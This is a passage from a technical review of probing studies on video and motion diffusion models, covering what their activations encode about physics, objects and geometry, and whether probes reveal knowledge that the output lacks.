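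Even so, this experiment comes closer than the IntPhys results to testing whether a model's activations indicate its own mistakes, but the signal was weak.

### Whether the signal depends on the exact path

Esmati and colleagues believe that random noise, as used by Tang and colleagues, hides most of the physics. As evidence, they repeated the backward run on Wan-1.3B with fewer, larger steps. Accuracy was 0.82 with 100 steps and not much lower with 40, but fell to 0.57 with 20. The recovered noise still regenerated the video with only mild loss of quality. Heun's method, which follows the path more closely by averaging two rates per step, restored part of the accuracy at 20 steps. They conclude that "the trajectory is what carries the physics".

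An AUC of at most 0.64 with random noise is only weak evidence for this, because human labels on unrelated generated videos are a much harder target than simulated clips in matched sets. Other results with random noise are strong. For example, Kneifl and colleagues read a ball's speed from Wan 2.1 almost perfectly with random noise. Speed and plausibility are different properties, but it would be odd if leaving the path erased only information about plausibility.

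The verifier's results also bear on the claim that physics is readable only on the exact path and in a form specific to it. Tang and colleagues trained the verifier on randomly noised latents, then applied it to runs that were generating videos. If the claim were true, a verifier trained off the path should have failed. It did slightly better than random choice, which is weak evidence against the claim if the difference is real.

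A simpler explanation for the drop at 20 steps may be that a backward run with large steps produces a latent that matches neither the true path nor the noisy mixtures from training, because its noise is the wrong kind or amount for the noise level given to the network. If so, the signal requires an input similar to those in training, which random noising also provides, rather than one particular path. The drop could also come from too few passes through the network. With 20 steps, the network has updated the latent only about 10 times by the halfway point, and Heun's method doubles the number of passes as well as improving accuracy.

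A direct test would add random noise to the same IntPhys clips, run them through the same Wan model and train the same probes. Accuracy near 80% would show that the exact path is unnecessary, while accuracy near 57% would support Esmati and colleagues' explanation. Changing the number of steps can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether encoders or generators carry more

In June 2026, Punzo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking from Esmati and colleagues, who reported theirs the same month. In the first version of the Punzo paper, the V-JEPA family did best and the generator LTX did worse. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the ranking.

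| | Esmati and colleagues | Punzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Wan-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B, LTX-2B | LTX with 13 billion parameters, distilled |
| Internal states | Backward run, 100 steps | Ten noise levels |
| Input to LTX | 97 frames, 256 × 256 pixels | 16 frames, 224 × 224 pixels |
| Benchmarks | IntPhys, InfLevel, IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) |
| Readout | Linear, from averaged tokens | Linear and small network from averaged tokens; attentive probe on all tokens |
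| Main score | Clips judged correctly, averaged over blocks | Whole scenes or pairs judged correctly, at the best block |

The readout explains most of the conflict. The scores below come from the first version. Guessing would get 17% of the IntPhys 2 scenes and 25% of the MVP pairs right. An MVP pair counts as right only if both clips get the right label.

| Probe | IntPhys 2: LTX | IntPhys 2: best encoder | MVP: LTX | MVP: best encoder |
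|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Small network | 47% | 57% | 69% | 87% |
| Attentive | 47% | 67% | 84% | 94% |

With linear probes, LTX is level with the best encoder on both benchmarks. The two-point difference on IntPhys 2 is a single scene out of 51. When clips are scored individually, LTX has the highest linear accuracy on IntPhys 2, at 62%. This agrees with Esmati and colleagues' finding that generators and encoders are about equal on that benchmark. The encoders pull ahead only when the probe can combine features nonlinearly or compare tokens.

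In the current version of the paper, which has new results for the attentive probe, V-JEPA no longer clearly leads. With one random seed, V-JEPA 2 got 40 of the 51 scenes right and VideoMAE got 39, so predicting features instead of pixels made no visible difference. LTX got 22, so the gap between the encoders and the generator is larger than in the earlier version.

Differences in input may explain some of that gap. V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames at 384 × 384 pixels and turned them into 4,608 tokens covering eight moments. LTX received smaller frames, and its autoencoder shrinks each side of a frame by a factor of 32 and merges every eight frames after the first. That leaves two or three moments and at most about 150 tokens, which gives an attentive probe very little from which to detect changes over time. With the 97 frames that Esmati and colleagues used, LTX would have covered 13 moments.

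Distillation could also matter, because it trains a generator to finish in a few large steps and may change what the network keeps at each step. However, choosing the best block favoured LTX, since Punzo and colleagues could pick from four depths at ten noise levels for LTX but only four depths for each encoder.

Nobody has run an attentive probe on Wan with full-length clips, so the finding that encoders score higher under stronger probes may not extend to generators in general. Neither study isolates the effect of learning to generate, because the models also differ in size, training data and architecture.

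Punzo and colleagues ran controls that make it unlikely that LTX's scores depend on appearance alone. Shuffling a clip's frames reduced LTX's linear-probe score on IntPhys 2 from 49% to 20%, close to chance, and its attentive-probe score on MVP from 84% to 35%. Part of these drops may occur because shuffled clips are unlike the ordinary video the model was trained on. The researchers also retrained the attentive probe with labels shuffled within each scene, and its score on LTX fell from 43% to 10%, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain its original score.

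## Where objects, motion and scene geometry appear inside a generator

Even a perfect plausibility probe would not show which properties of a scene a generator's activations carry, or where. If a generator represents appearance, objects, motion and geometry at separate levels, probes for them should work best at different depths or noise levels. Researchers first looked for these differences in image generators, which are smaller than video generators and don't have to keep frames consistent.

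### Early evidence from image generators

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures without distance measurements. One linear probe separated the main object from the background. Another predicted how far each part of the picture was from the viewer, which vision researchers call depth. Generated images have no true labels, so the researchers ran two other vision models on the finished pictures and used their output as labels.

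After 5 of 15 denoising steps, a probe's predicted outline of the main object overlapped the labelled outline with a score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. By the last step, the score had risen only to 0.85, while the error in predicted distance had fallen from 0.53 to 0.47. Probes on a network with random weights did no better than an overlap of 0.30 and a distance error of 0.95, so training must make this information much easier to read.

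Objects and geometry became readable in the same few steps, which gives little sign that they are represented at separate levels. But the layout was readable well before the picture was recognizable. The model used to label distances failed on the half-finished pictures until step 11. This comparison favors the probes, because Chen and colleagues trained them on activations from noisy latents, while the labeling model was trained on clean images. Decoding the estimated clean latent instead of the noisy one would have been fairer.

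A year later, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested more properties on real photographs. They marked two regions in a photo, averaged Stable Diffusion's activations over each, and trained a linear classifier to answer a question about the pair, such as whether a table supports a paper or whether a shadow belongs to a person. Stable Diffusion did well on planes, support, shadows and distance, but worse on materials and occlusion. Occlusion bears most directly on objects, because the classifier must tell whether two visible pieces belong to a single object that something else partly hides.

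Zhan and colleagues also found that the best noise level differed between properties. This is only weak evidence of separate levels along the noise axis, because they searched many combinations of layer and noise level for each property, and when neighbouring settings score about equally, the best one can differ by chance.

### Speed, momentum and gravity in three video generators

Kneifl and colleagues simulated three scenarios, with 200 clips of each. One shows rolling balls. In another, two balls collide without losing energy. In the last, a ball flies in an arc under gravity that varies from clip to clip but is only about 2% of the Earth's. The flight therefore looks like extreme slow motion, and the ball never lands.

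Gravity is a good test because a single picture can't show it. Suppose a ball's height at four equally spaced moments is 10, 13, 14 and 13. It rises by 3, then by 1, then falls by 1, so its vertical velocity drops by 2 at each step. Gravity causes this constant drop, and measuring it takes at least three heights.

The researchers ran the clips through Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, with the clean first frame and an empty prompt. In each cell below, the first number is the R² of a probe on the tokens in a disk around the ball, and the second is the R² of a probe on the whole picture. As before, signal and noise are equal, and the scores are averages over ten blocks.

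| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.64 |
| Direction of a rolling ball (x component) | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.53 |
| Gravity | 0.92 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 0.17 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.71 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.64 |
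| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.06 | 0.03 / −0.04 |

Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that high probe scores for speed and direction may only mean that the network removes noise well, since a probe can also read these quantities from the clean latent. The scores for gravity and launch angle are better evidence that the network does more than remove noise. Even at the lowest noise level tested, probes on the activations scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher on these two quantities than probes on the input.

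In a single pass, the transformers' activations depend only on the latent, the first frame, the noise level and the prompt, so any information about this particular ball's path must already be in the latent or the first frame. The transformers therefore cannot literally "add information beyond their input", as the researchers write. They convert that information into a form that can be decoded with a weighted sum. This is a real computation, but calling the result "gravity" overstates it. Only gravity bends the ball's path in these clips, so a probe that detects the path's curvature would score just as well as one that detects a representation of a force.

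The low scores for the angle between two balls' paths are also ambiguous. In Wan and CogVideoX, probes could read the direction components of each ball with an R² of about 0.95. The angle can be calculated from the two directions, but a weighted sum can't in general do this. The networks apparently don't represent the angle directly, although they contain the information needed to compute it.

### What the tokens around the ball contain

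The disk covers only 1 to 2% of the tokens, so averaging over the whole picture dilutes any information in the ball's tokens. If that information is local, the readout from the disk should be better. To test this, the researchers placed a disk of the same size away from the ball. When this decoy stayed in one place, the readout became much worse, particularly in CogVideoX. Distant parts of the floor therefore carry relatively little information about the ball.

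For total momentum, however, the whole picture gives the better readout in all three models. Total momentum depends on both balls, and a heavy ball contributes more to it than a light one. In these clips heavier balls are also larger, so they cover more tokens and count for more in an average over the whole picture. The disk readout averages over the balls, which probably loses some of this weighting.

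The disk readout has a weakness, though, because the researchers placed the disk using the ball's position from the simulator, so the choice of tokens depends on the ball's path. If a token's activations indicate its position in the picture, averaging them across the chosen tokens reveals where the disk has been. With the range of speeds and starting points in the rolling clips, the disk's average position alone could explain about two thirds of the variance in one component of the direction. Applying the same disk to the latent doesn't fully control for this, because the latent has no explicit code for position.

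A second decoy addressed the problem by following a mirror image of the ball's path, so it revealed the same movement without covering the ball. It still carried some information about direction, but much less than the ball's own tokens. The researchers report this control for one middle block, with equal parts signal and noise. Their most striking claim is that when the latent was 99% noise and 1% clean video, probes on the input were at chance while probes on the activations already read the rolling motion precisely. The network may have combined faint traces of the ball from many frames, or the disk may have revealed the path. Running the mirrored decoy at that noise level would help distinguish these explanations.

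Probes could also predict gravity from the disk in a single latent frame, with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81 in the activations, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 in the clean latent. The transformer must therefore combine information from several frames and store the result at the ball's position in each. Again, the disk's position could explain part of these scores. If the disk's height in the picture tracks the ball's height, its position would explain about a fifth of the variance in gravity halfway through the clip and about half at the end, which could account for the lowest scores but not the highest.

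The collision clips show how local this storage is in time, because each ball has one speed before the impact and another after it. Probes predicted each speed best from tokens in the same phase. Tokens from before the impact also carried information about the later speed, and probes on them reached 80% of the same-phase score in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. Probes that predicted the earlier speed from tokens after the impact reached 67%, 51% and 10%. Kneifl and colleagues describe the information about the later speed in earlier tokens as anticipation, but the network had the whole clip as input and could have copied that speed from later frames.

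### Whether the readout survives a change of scene

A probe for speed might work only when the floor or ball looks a particular way. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues fitted probes on one kind of scene and applied them to scenes that differed in one way: a checkerboard floor instead of a wooden one, a soda can instead of the ball, a side view instead of a view from above, or five colliding balls instead of two.

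The probes mostly did badly when applied unchanged, with a median R² of 0.16 over all models, changes and quantities. The researchers then used ten videos from the new scene to fit a scale and an offset, leaving the probe's weights alone. This correction can raise R² greatly when a probe's outputs have the right order and relative spacing but the wrong scale and offset. For example, if the true speeds are 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the probe outputs 9, 13, 17 and 21, R² is −12.8, but halving each output and subtracting 0.5 makes all four exactly right.

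After this correction, the median R² was 0.876 for Wan (compared with 0.981 within the original scenes), 0.905 for CogVideoX (compared with 0.977) and 0.295 for Open-Sora (compared with 0.842). For speed alone, the disk probes scored as follows before and after the correction.

| Change | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard floor | 0.42 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.89 | −30.70 → 0.06 |
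| Can instead of ball | −2.27 → 0.94 | −3.29 → 0.93 | −25.84 → 0.72 |
| View from the side | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.38 → 0.47 | −21.79 → 0.05 |
| Five balls instead of two | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.92 | −2.07 → 0.32 |

The results for Wan and CogVideoX are strong evidence against the hypothesis that generators represent only appearance tied to familiar scenes. The code for speed still works for a can, so it can't depend only on how rolling balls look. The change from two balls to five is even stronger evidence, because it needed almost no correction. The same weights recover each ball's speed from its own tokens, even when several balls move in different directions.

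However, the changed units are a problem for the physics-engine hypothesis. An engine that stored speed as a reusable variable would have to use the same scale for a can and a ball. Otherwise, its rule for updating positions would move one of them too far. Later blocks might correct for the difference in scale, but nobody has shown that they do. In the side view, a ball that rolls away from the camera crosses little of the picture, however fast it moves. A code for speed in three-dimensional space should still work much better in this view than a code for motion across the picture, so the drop to about 0.5 suggests that the probes mostly detect motion across the picture.

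A probe that scores well on one kind of scene may fail on another. Open-Sora's disk probe predicted the speed of rolling balls with an R² of 0.91, but failed almost completely when the floor changed.

Probes on the whole picture transferred well only from the ball to the can. Their median scores were close to zero on a new floor, from a new angle or with more balls, even after the correction. Almost all the tokens they average over show the background, so a failed transfer can reflect which tokens a probe uses as much as what the network represents.

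### Blocks that match points between frames

To keep an object consistent, a generator has to connect the object's parts across frames. *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (Nam, Son and colleagues, 2025) looked for these connections in attention. In each block, every token produces two vectors, a query and a key, and takes in the most information from tokens whose keys best match its query.

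DiffTrack follows a point through a generated video, starting from a chosen spot in the first frame, such as one on a fox. In each later latent frame, it finds the token whose key best matches the query of the starting point, then joins these matches into a track. The researchers compared this track with the output of a separate tracking program because generated videos have no ground-truth tracks. DiffTrack needs no trained probe, so it avoids the risk that the result comes from the probe's training rather than from the generator.

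Accurate matches don't show that a block contributes to consistency, because the block may hardly attend to the matching token. Nam and colleagues therefore also scored how strongly each block attends to its best match and how much it attends to other frames, and combined these scores with accuracy. In CogVideoX-2B, blocks 13, 17 and 21 of 30 stood out. The 20 best of 1,500 combinations of block and denoising step all came from one block. CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo also relied on a few blocks.

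Some other blocks of CogVideoX-2B matched each point with high confidence to the same place in the next frame, regardless of where the object had moved. Position in the frame dominated the queries and keys in these blocks. This makes the worry about the disk in the previous experiments more concrete, since at least some blocks of a related model clearly carry position.

Matching improved as noise fell, then worsened slightly near the last steps. Nam and colleagues suggest that early steps rely more on the prompt and on attention within each frame to settle the layout, and that the last steps refine appearance.

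The test used only the 100 videos that people picked as having the best motion and picture quality, out of those generated from 600 prompts. The results therefore show how the model matches points when generation goes well, but not whether matching fails when an object splits or vanishes.

To improve the videos, the researchers also steered the model away from a second prediction, made with attention between frames switched off in the selected blocks. Viewers preferred the resulting motion in 85% of comparisons for CogVideoX-2B and 59% for CogVideoX-5B. This fits the view that these blocks matter for motion, but steering away from a prediction damaged in other blocks might also help.

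The same kind of tracking on real videos was right 46.3% of the time in the original CogVideoX-2B, averaged over several tolerances, but only 16.4% of the time in a version its developers had trained further to animate still images. Yet Kneifl and colleagues' probes read speed almost perfectly from another image-to-video model in the same family. The two models differ in size and generation, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a network can represent an object's speed without accurately matching each of the object's points through attention.

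### Geometry and semantics in Veo 3

In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied Google's Veo 3, which outside researchers can't examine. They added noise to real videos, ran each through the network once and tested what they could read from it at every depth and noise level. They covered more kinds of property in a single model than the other studies did, so their work tests more directly whether different properties appear at separate levels.

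For semantics (what a video shows rather than how it looks), the researchers trained probes to classify short clips of people handling objects. The actions differ in fine details of motion, such as whether someone pours something into a cup or only pretends to. For geometry, they trained small networks to predict how far everything in the frame was from the camera, and how far the camera had moved and turned.

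| Property | Best depth | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Action, linear probe | About 70% | About 60% |
| Action, attentive probe | About 80% | About 30% |
| Distance from the camera | About 80% | About 30% |
| Camera movement | About 75% | About 60% |

The readouts all worked best between 70 and 80% of the way through the network, so it has no separate levels for geometry and semantics. They were also fairly accurate, with an error in distance about 11% lower than the best earlier result with an unmodified video model and a score for camera movement close to that of a strong image encoder.

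The best noise levels differ more, but they don't put the properties in a clear order. In the two rows for actions, a different probe moved the best noise level from 60% to 30%. King and colleagues suggest that details become more tied to particular patches as noise falls, so a linear probe on the average across patches loses them while an attentive probe can still find them. Distance and camera movement may differ for a similar reason. Predicting the distance of every pixel requires sharp edges, whereas coarse cues, such as how the walls shift and turn, reveal a good deal about how the camera moves.

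The researchers also ran a test that required no training. For each of 1,024 videos, they listed the ten most similar videos according to the generator's activations and the ten most similar according to another model, such as a language model that had processed only the captions. They measured how much the two lists overlapped. Two unrelated lists would share at least one video about one time in ten.

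In Veo 3, this agreement peaked at two depths in the network. In Wan 2.2, it peaked only once, at about 25% depth. Agreement was highest at 60% noise in both models. The same kind of information can therefore be most accessible early in one generator and late in another, so a map of levels for one model may not apply to another.

### From background to objects in Wan 2.2

Wang and colleagues come closest to claiming that blocks have distinct roles. They measured the length of each token's activation vector in Wan 2.2 and plotted the lengths as heat maps. In the first ten of 40 blocks, the long vectors were mostly in the background and the overall structure of the scene. In later blocks, they were increasingly in the objects mentioned in the prompt. The pattern repeated at every denoising step.

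The maps show where activations are large, but not what information they contain. A small activation vector can encode an object's speed, and later blocks may not use anything in a large one. In the closely related Wan 2.1, probes can decode the ball's motion from early blocks, so these maps don't reliably show when information about an object first becomes available.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers had the model single out one of two objects on a blank background, then replaced the activations at one block with those from a run with the other arrangement of objects. They tested ten pairs of objects, such as a cat and a dog, with five random seeds each. Replacing activations in early blocks seldom changed which object the model singled out, but replacing them somewhere between blocks 15 and 35 often did, and the effect faded towards the last blocks.

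This is evidence that activations in the middle of the network contain information about which object to generate, and that this information affects the output. It doesn't show that the object is determined in the middle blocks, because each block's activations also include information passed on from earlier blocks. It also doesn't show whether objects and motion appear in a particular order, which would require a second curve for swaps that change only the motion.

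Wang and colleagues base their claim that objects come before motion on the generator's estimates of the clean, finished video. Early estimates show a car or a door standing still, and movement appears only in later steps, a pattern they call "perception before action". But early estimates average over many possible videos. If the car might drive off in several directions, averaging blurs its movement but leaves the car clear at its starting point. The still car therefore shows that its motion is undecided, not that the network processes objects before motion.

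### Where the studies place each property

| Property | Model | Depth | Noise level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main object, distance | Stable Diffusion | Not compared here | Readable after 5 of 15 steps | Chen and colleagues |
| Speed, direction, gravity | Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 | Readable from the first blocks, best early to middle | Best with much noise | Kneifl and colleagues |
| The same | Open-Sora 2.0 | Similar at most depths | Better from about halfway | Kneifl and colleagues |
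| Position, contact | Wan 2.2 (5 billion) | Readable from the first block | Not compared here | Jain and Wu |
| Matching points | CogVideoX-2B | Blocks 13, 17 and 21 of 30 | Better as noise falls | Nam and colleagues |
| Choice of object | Wan 2.2 (14 billion) | Between blocks 15 and 35 of 40 | Tested at the first step | Wang and colleagues |
| Actions, distance, camera | Veo 3 | 70–80% | 30–60% | King and colleagues |
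| Plausibility | Wan-1.3B | Block 22 of 30 | Little difference | Esmati and colleagues |

The clearest differences in depth in the table are between kinds of measurement. Simple quantities of a single object are readable in early blocks, while actions, plausibility and the choice of an object peak or have their strongest effects in middle or later blocks. The table doesn't support a sequence of appearance, objects, motion and geometry from the first block to the last. In Wan 2.1, motion is readable almost everywhere, and so is a ball's size, which is part of its appearance.

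The generators differ from the video encoders that Joseph and colleagues studied mainly in where direction becomes readable. Direction could be read from the first blocks of the generators, but in the encoders it became reliably readable only around the jump they found a third of the way in. Speed could be read from the earliest blocks in both kinds of model, and plausibility is a late signal in both.

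The generators have a head start because their autoencoder has already merged groups of four frames, whereas an encoder such as V-JEPA 2 starts from patches of raw pixels. Even before the first block, a probe on the ball's tokens in Wan's half-noisy input predicts the two components of direction with R² values of 0.92 and 0.79. Reading from a disk that follows the ball also helps, because it supplies the ball's position, and traces of direction in the encoders' early blocks were tied to particular places in the picture. Running the rolling clips through both kinds of model with the same readout would show whether any difference remains.

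The studies' results on noise also seem to conflict. In CogVideoX, the ball's motion is easiest to read when the latent is very noisy, but points match best when it is much cleaner. Matching points requires more precision, because a correct match has to land on the right few tokens, while a ball's general course can be clear from a blurred trace over many frames. Kneifl and colleagues also gave the model a trace of a real path and a clean first frame, whereas Nam and colleagues recorded the model while object positions were still unsettled. Both results fit a coarse-to-fine progression in which each property becomes more precise as the noise falls, rather than one property following another.

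### Whether local storage amounts to an object model

Kneifl and colleagues call their finding an "object-centric representation". That description has some support, since each ball's tokens encode that ball's speed, the same weights work for two balls and for five, and nobody trained the networks to separate objects.

But the same results could come from a map of motion that doesn't represent objects. A network could store how the surface at each token is moving without marking which tokens belong to the same object. The tokens in a disk around a ball would then still give the ball's speed. In these experiments, the simulator, not the network, determined which tokens belonged to which ball.

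Information about gravity in a single latent frame goes somewhat beyond a map of momentary motion, because gravity concerns how motion changes. But a map could also include the acceleration at each location.

An engine would also keep the same entry for a ball as it moves. A diffusion transformer instead has a separate set of tokens for the ball in each latent frame, or 21 sets in Wan's case. Attention can keep these sets consistent, and the blocks that match points may do this. But 21 consistent local records still differ from a single record that a rule updates from moment to moment.

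A ball hidden behind a screen would test whether a generator tracks objects or only maps visible motion better than a visible ball would. The tokens at the ball's hidden position show only the screen, so a map of visible motion would have nothing to store there, while a model that tracks the ball would need to store its speed somewhere. Researchers could fit a probe on visible balls and apply it to the tokens where the hidden ball should be. If the probe failed, they would still have to search elsewhere, because the network might store the information in the tokens for the last frame that showed the ball. Two identical balls that cross behind the screen would be a harder test, since the network would have to keep track of which is which.

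None of the three scenarios included a hidden object. Kneifl and colleagues also note that they probed physical states, not whether the laws connecting those states hold. Their results favour distributed information with considerable local organisation. The results are also compatible with a physics engine, but these probes couldn't detect two things an engine would need: a way to bind a set of tokens into one lasting object, and a rule that uses the stored speed to determine where that object goes next.

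## Whether probes find knowledge the output lacks

Probes read speed, gravity and plausibility more easily from a generator's activations than from its input latent. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the transformer constructs the plausibility signal itself and that these models sometimes contain knowledge their output lacks. In November 2026, the independent researcher Ghorbani objected that such comparisons measure how easily a probe can read information, not whether the output lacks it. Ghorbani had looked for hidden knowledge of physics in human-motion generators, hoping to use it to stop bad samples early, but found almost none.

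### Why processing cannot add information

A transformer's activations a depend only on the noisy latent Z_t, the prompt u and the noise level, and the clean estimate Ẑ only on the activations, the noisy latent and the noise level. Let y be any fact about the video, such as whether a ball vanishes. The mutual information I(y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about y, for someone with unlimited computing power. Then

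I(y; Ẑ) ≤ I(y; a, Z_t) ≤ I(y; Z_t, u).

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the activations and the noisy latent can compute the estimate, and so can make every prediction the estimate allows. Anyone who has the noisy latent and the prompt can compute the activations by running the network.

When researchers run an existing clip through a generator, the noisy latent is made from the clean latent, sometimes with random noise unrelated to the label, so no block can contain more information about plausibility than the clean latent and the prompt together. The data processing inequality also makes "knows more than it shows" trivially true in one sense. The estimate is computed from the activations and the noisy latent, so together they always contain at least as much information as it does.

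However, processing can make information easier to read. Suppose two numbers describe a clip, each 1 if an object is present and 0 if it is absent. The object should neither appear nor vanish.

| Start | End | Possible? | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 |

The first two columns determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can separate the possible clips from the impossible ones. With any weights p and q, the possible clips score p + q and 0 and the impossible ones score p and q, so both kinds have the same average. A network that computes the absolute change from one column to the other adds no information, yet a linear probe on its output would classify every clip correctly.

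### Measuring what a layer adds

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of usable information. They fix a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, and measure how much the best predictor's expected error falls when it can use the input X. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. An encrypted message, for example, contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can hardly use it.

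To find out what a layer contributes, it isn't enough to compare its score with the estimate's. A layer might score worse overall and still contain something that the estimate lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, dealt with the same problem in language models by training one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the layer. Ghorbani uses the model's own clean estimate as the baseline:

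gain from the layer = R²(estimate + layer) − R²(estimate).

A positive gain means the chosen predictors can get information about the final sample from the layer that they can't get from the estimate. The result depends on those predictors, so Ghorbani tuned linear probes and small neural networks in the same way for the estimate and the layer.

### What random labels can rule out

A flexible probe may also score well because it has learned the task with little help from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking this by training the same kind of probe on random labels, for example a random part of speech for each distinct word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random labels. On real parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but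 more selective.

However, low selectivity (a small gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels) may not mean that the probe learned the task by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.48% on random word labels, only about 20 points below its score on real labels, but other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The activations may have helped with the random task, because activations that identify each word are useful for any fixed labelling of words.

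High selectivity is also limited as evidence, because a probe on a generator's input could be highly selective too, so the control can't show that the network built the representation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. Kneifl and colleagues ran a version of the control by shuffling the physical quantities among their clips 50 times, and R² fell to −0.056 on average. Their high scores are therefore very unlikely to have come from chance matches among thousands of features, but the test doesn't show how much of the information the latent already held.

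Random labels are more useful when researchers assign them within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model's internal states lead to success. States early in a chain of reasoning lead to success more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position exposes this shortcut. The equivalent for IntPhys is to shuffle labels only among the four versions of a scene, as Ghorbani did.

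### The test on generated human motion

MDM and MotionDiffuse are diffusion models that turn a text prompt into six seconds of human motion. They output the joints of a moving skeleton, so software can compute the physics of any motion, including every intermediate estimate. Ghorbani recorded all eight layers of each network while the models generated 9,000 motions from 250 prompts, and nearly 9,000 more from prompts about jumping. Because the models generated these motions themselves, the dispute over added noise and backward runs doesn't apply to them.

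The probes had to predict the physics of the finished motion from what the model had computed after a fifth of the denoising steps. One target was dynamic balance, or how far the body's centre of mass, shifted ahead to allow for its velocity, lies inside or outside the area under the feet. Another was flight, when neither foot touches the ground. The results below are for the 50-step version of MDM. Balance and fall rate are scored by R² and flight by AUC.

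| Property of the finished motion | Computed directly from the estimate | Linear probe on a layer | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Flight | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate of jumps | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.428 |

In the first two columns of scores, a trained probe on the layer predicts all three properties better than the physics of the estimate does, which seems to suggest hidden knowledge. For balance and flight, however, the layer has no advantage when a trained probe is used on the estimate too. Adding a layer to the estimate improved scores on these two properties by at most 0.01 in every model tested, including a version of MDM with 1,000 steps.

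To check whether the procedure had found zero gain only because it couldn't detect a real one, Ghorbani planted a weak artificial signal in the layer's activations, strong enough to raise R² by 0.005 if a probe used it linearly. For predicting balance, the measured gain was 0.013, because the tuned readouts extracted more than the linear amount. For predicting flight, the AUC was already near its maximum and barely changed. The planted signal was detectable when Ghorbani compared only motions from the same prompt at the same frame, but by that measure the layer's original activations still added nothing.

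The comparison was slightly uneven because the tuned readout of the estimate also received balance, foot height and similar quantities that Ghorbani's software had computed from it, while the readout of the layer received only activations. In MDM, the estimate's raw features alone did about as well as the layer on balance (0.869 against 0.863), so the estimate's lead came from the extra quantities. In MotionDiffuse, the raw features did much better than the layer even without them. With linear readouts only, adding a layer brought small gains, up to 0.02 in MDM and 0.05 to 0.07 in MotionDiffuse. The finding of no hidden knowledge therefore applies only relative to fairly strong readouts.

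### How fast a jump will fall

The fall rate is the exception, because adding a layer raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428, a gain of 0.077 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The gain was still 0.069 in frames where the estimate already showed the body in the air, so the layer provided more than the timing of the jump. Giving the readout the text prompt didn't remove the gain either.

The gain shrank as generation went on, to 0.043 after two fifths of the steps and below 0.02 after three fifths. It had to vanish by the end because the estimate then becomes the finished motion. The 1,000-step version of MDM showed a similar overall gain, but the gain within the same prompt and frame was only 0.021. In MotionDiffuse the gain was 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repeat fits.

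So the layers can briefly carry usable information about a jump that the estimate doesn't yet show. Early estimates average over many possible outcomes, which may obscure how the jump curves. But this early information is about the motion the model will generate, which may not be physically correct. If a layer's activity predicts a downward acceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it predicts the model's error, but the layer may not represent the correct value of 9.81.

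### Plausibility in Wan's clean latent

Ghorbani also re-examined Esmati and colleagues' finding that a linear probe on the clean latent did no better than guessing. Their public code doesn't include that probe, so Ghorbani rebuilt it from their description. The Wan 2.1 autoencoder turned each of 360 IntPhys clips into 25 latent frames, each with 32 by 32 positions and 16 numbers per position. Ghorbani then tested how well several readouts could separate possible from impossible clips, keeping all four versions of a scene on the same side of every split.

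| Readout of the clean latent | Per-video accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole clip | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Each frame averaged over a 4 × 4 grid | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| The same, plus signed changes between frames | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Absolute changes between frames, without the grid (with frame averages) | 53.4% | 57.4% |
| Absolute changes between frames, on the grid | 61.8% | 77.9% |
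| Small neural network over time | 50.4% | 53.9% |

Ignoring the sign of each change was enough to make plausibility readable, as in the four-clip example, so the information was already in the latent. The small neural network could in principle have learned to take absolute values, but it had only about 290 training clips.

The per-video result is much weaker than the pairwise one, as it was for V-JEPA. An accuracy of 61.8% means about 222 correct clips out of 360, compared with 180 from guessing.

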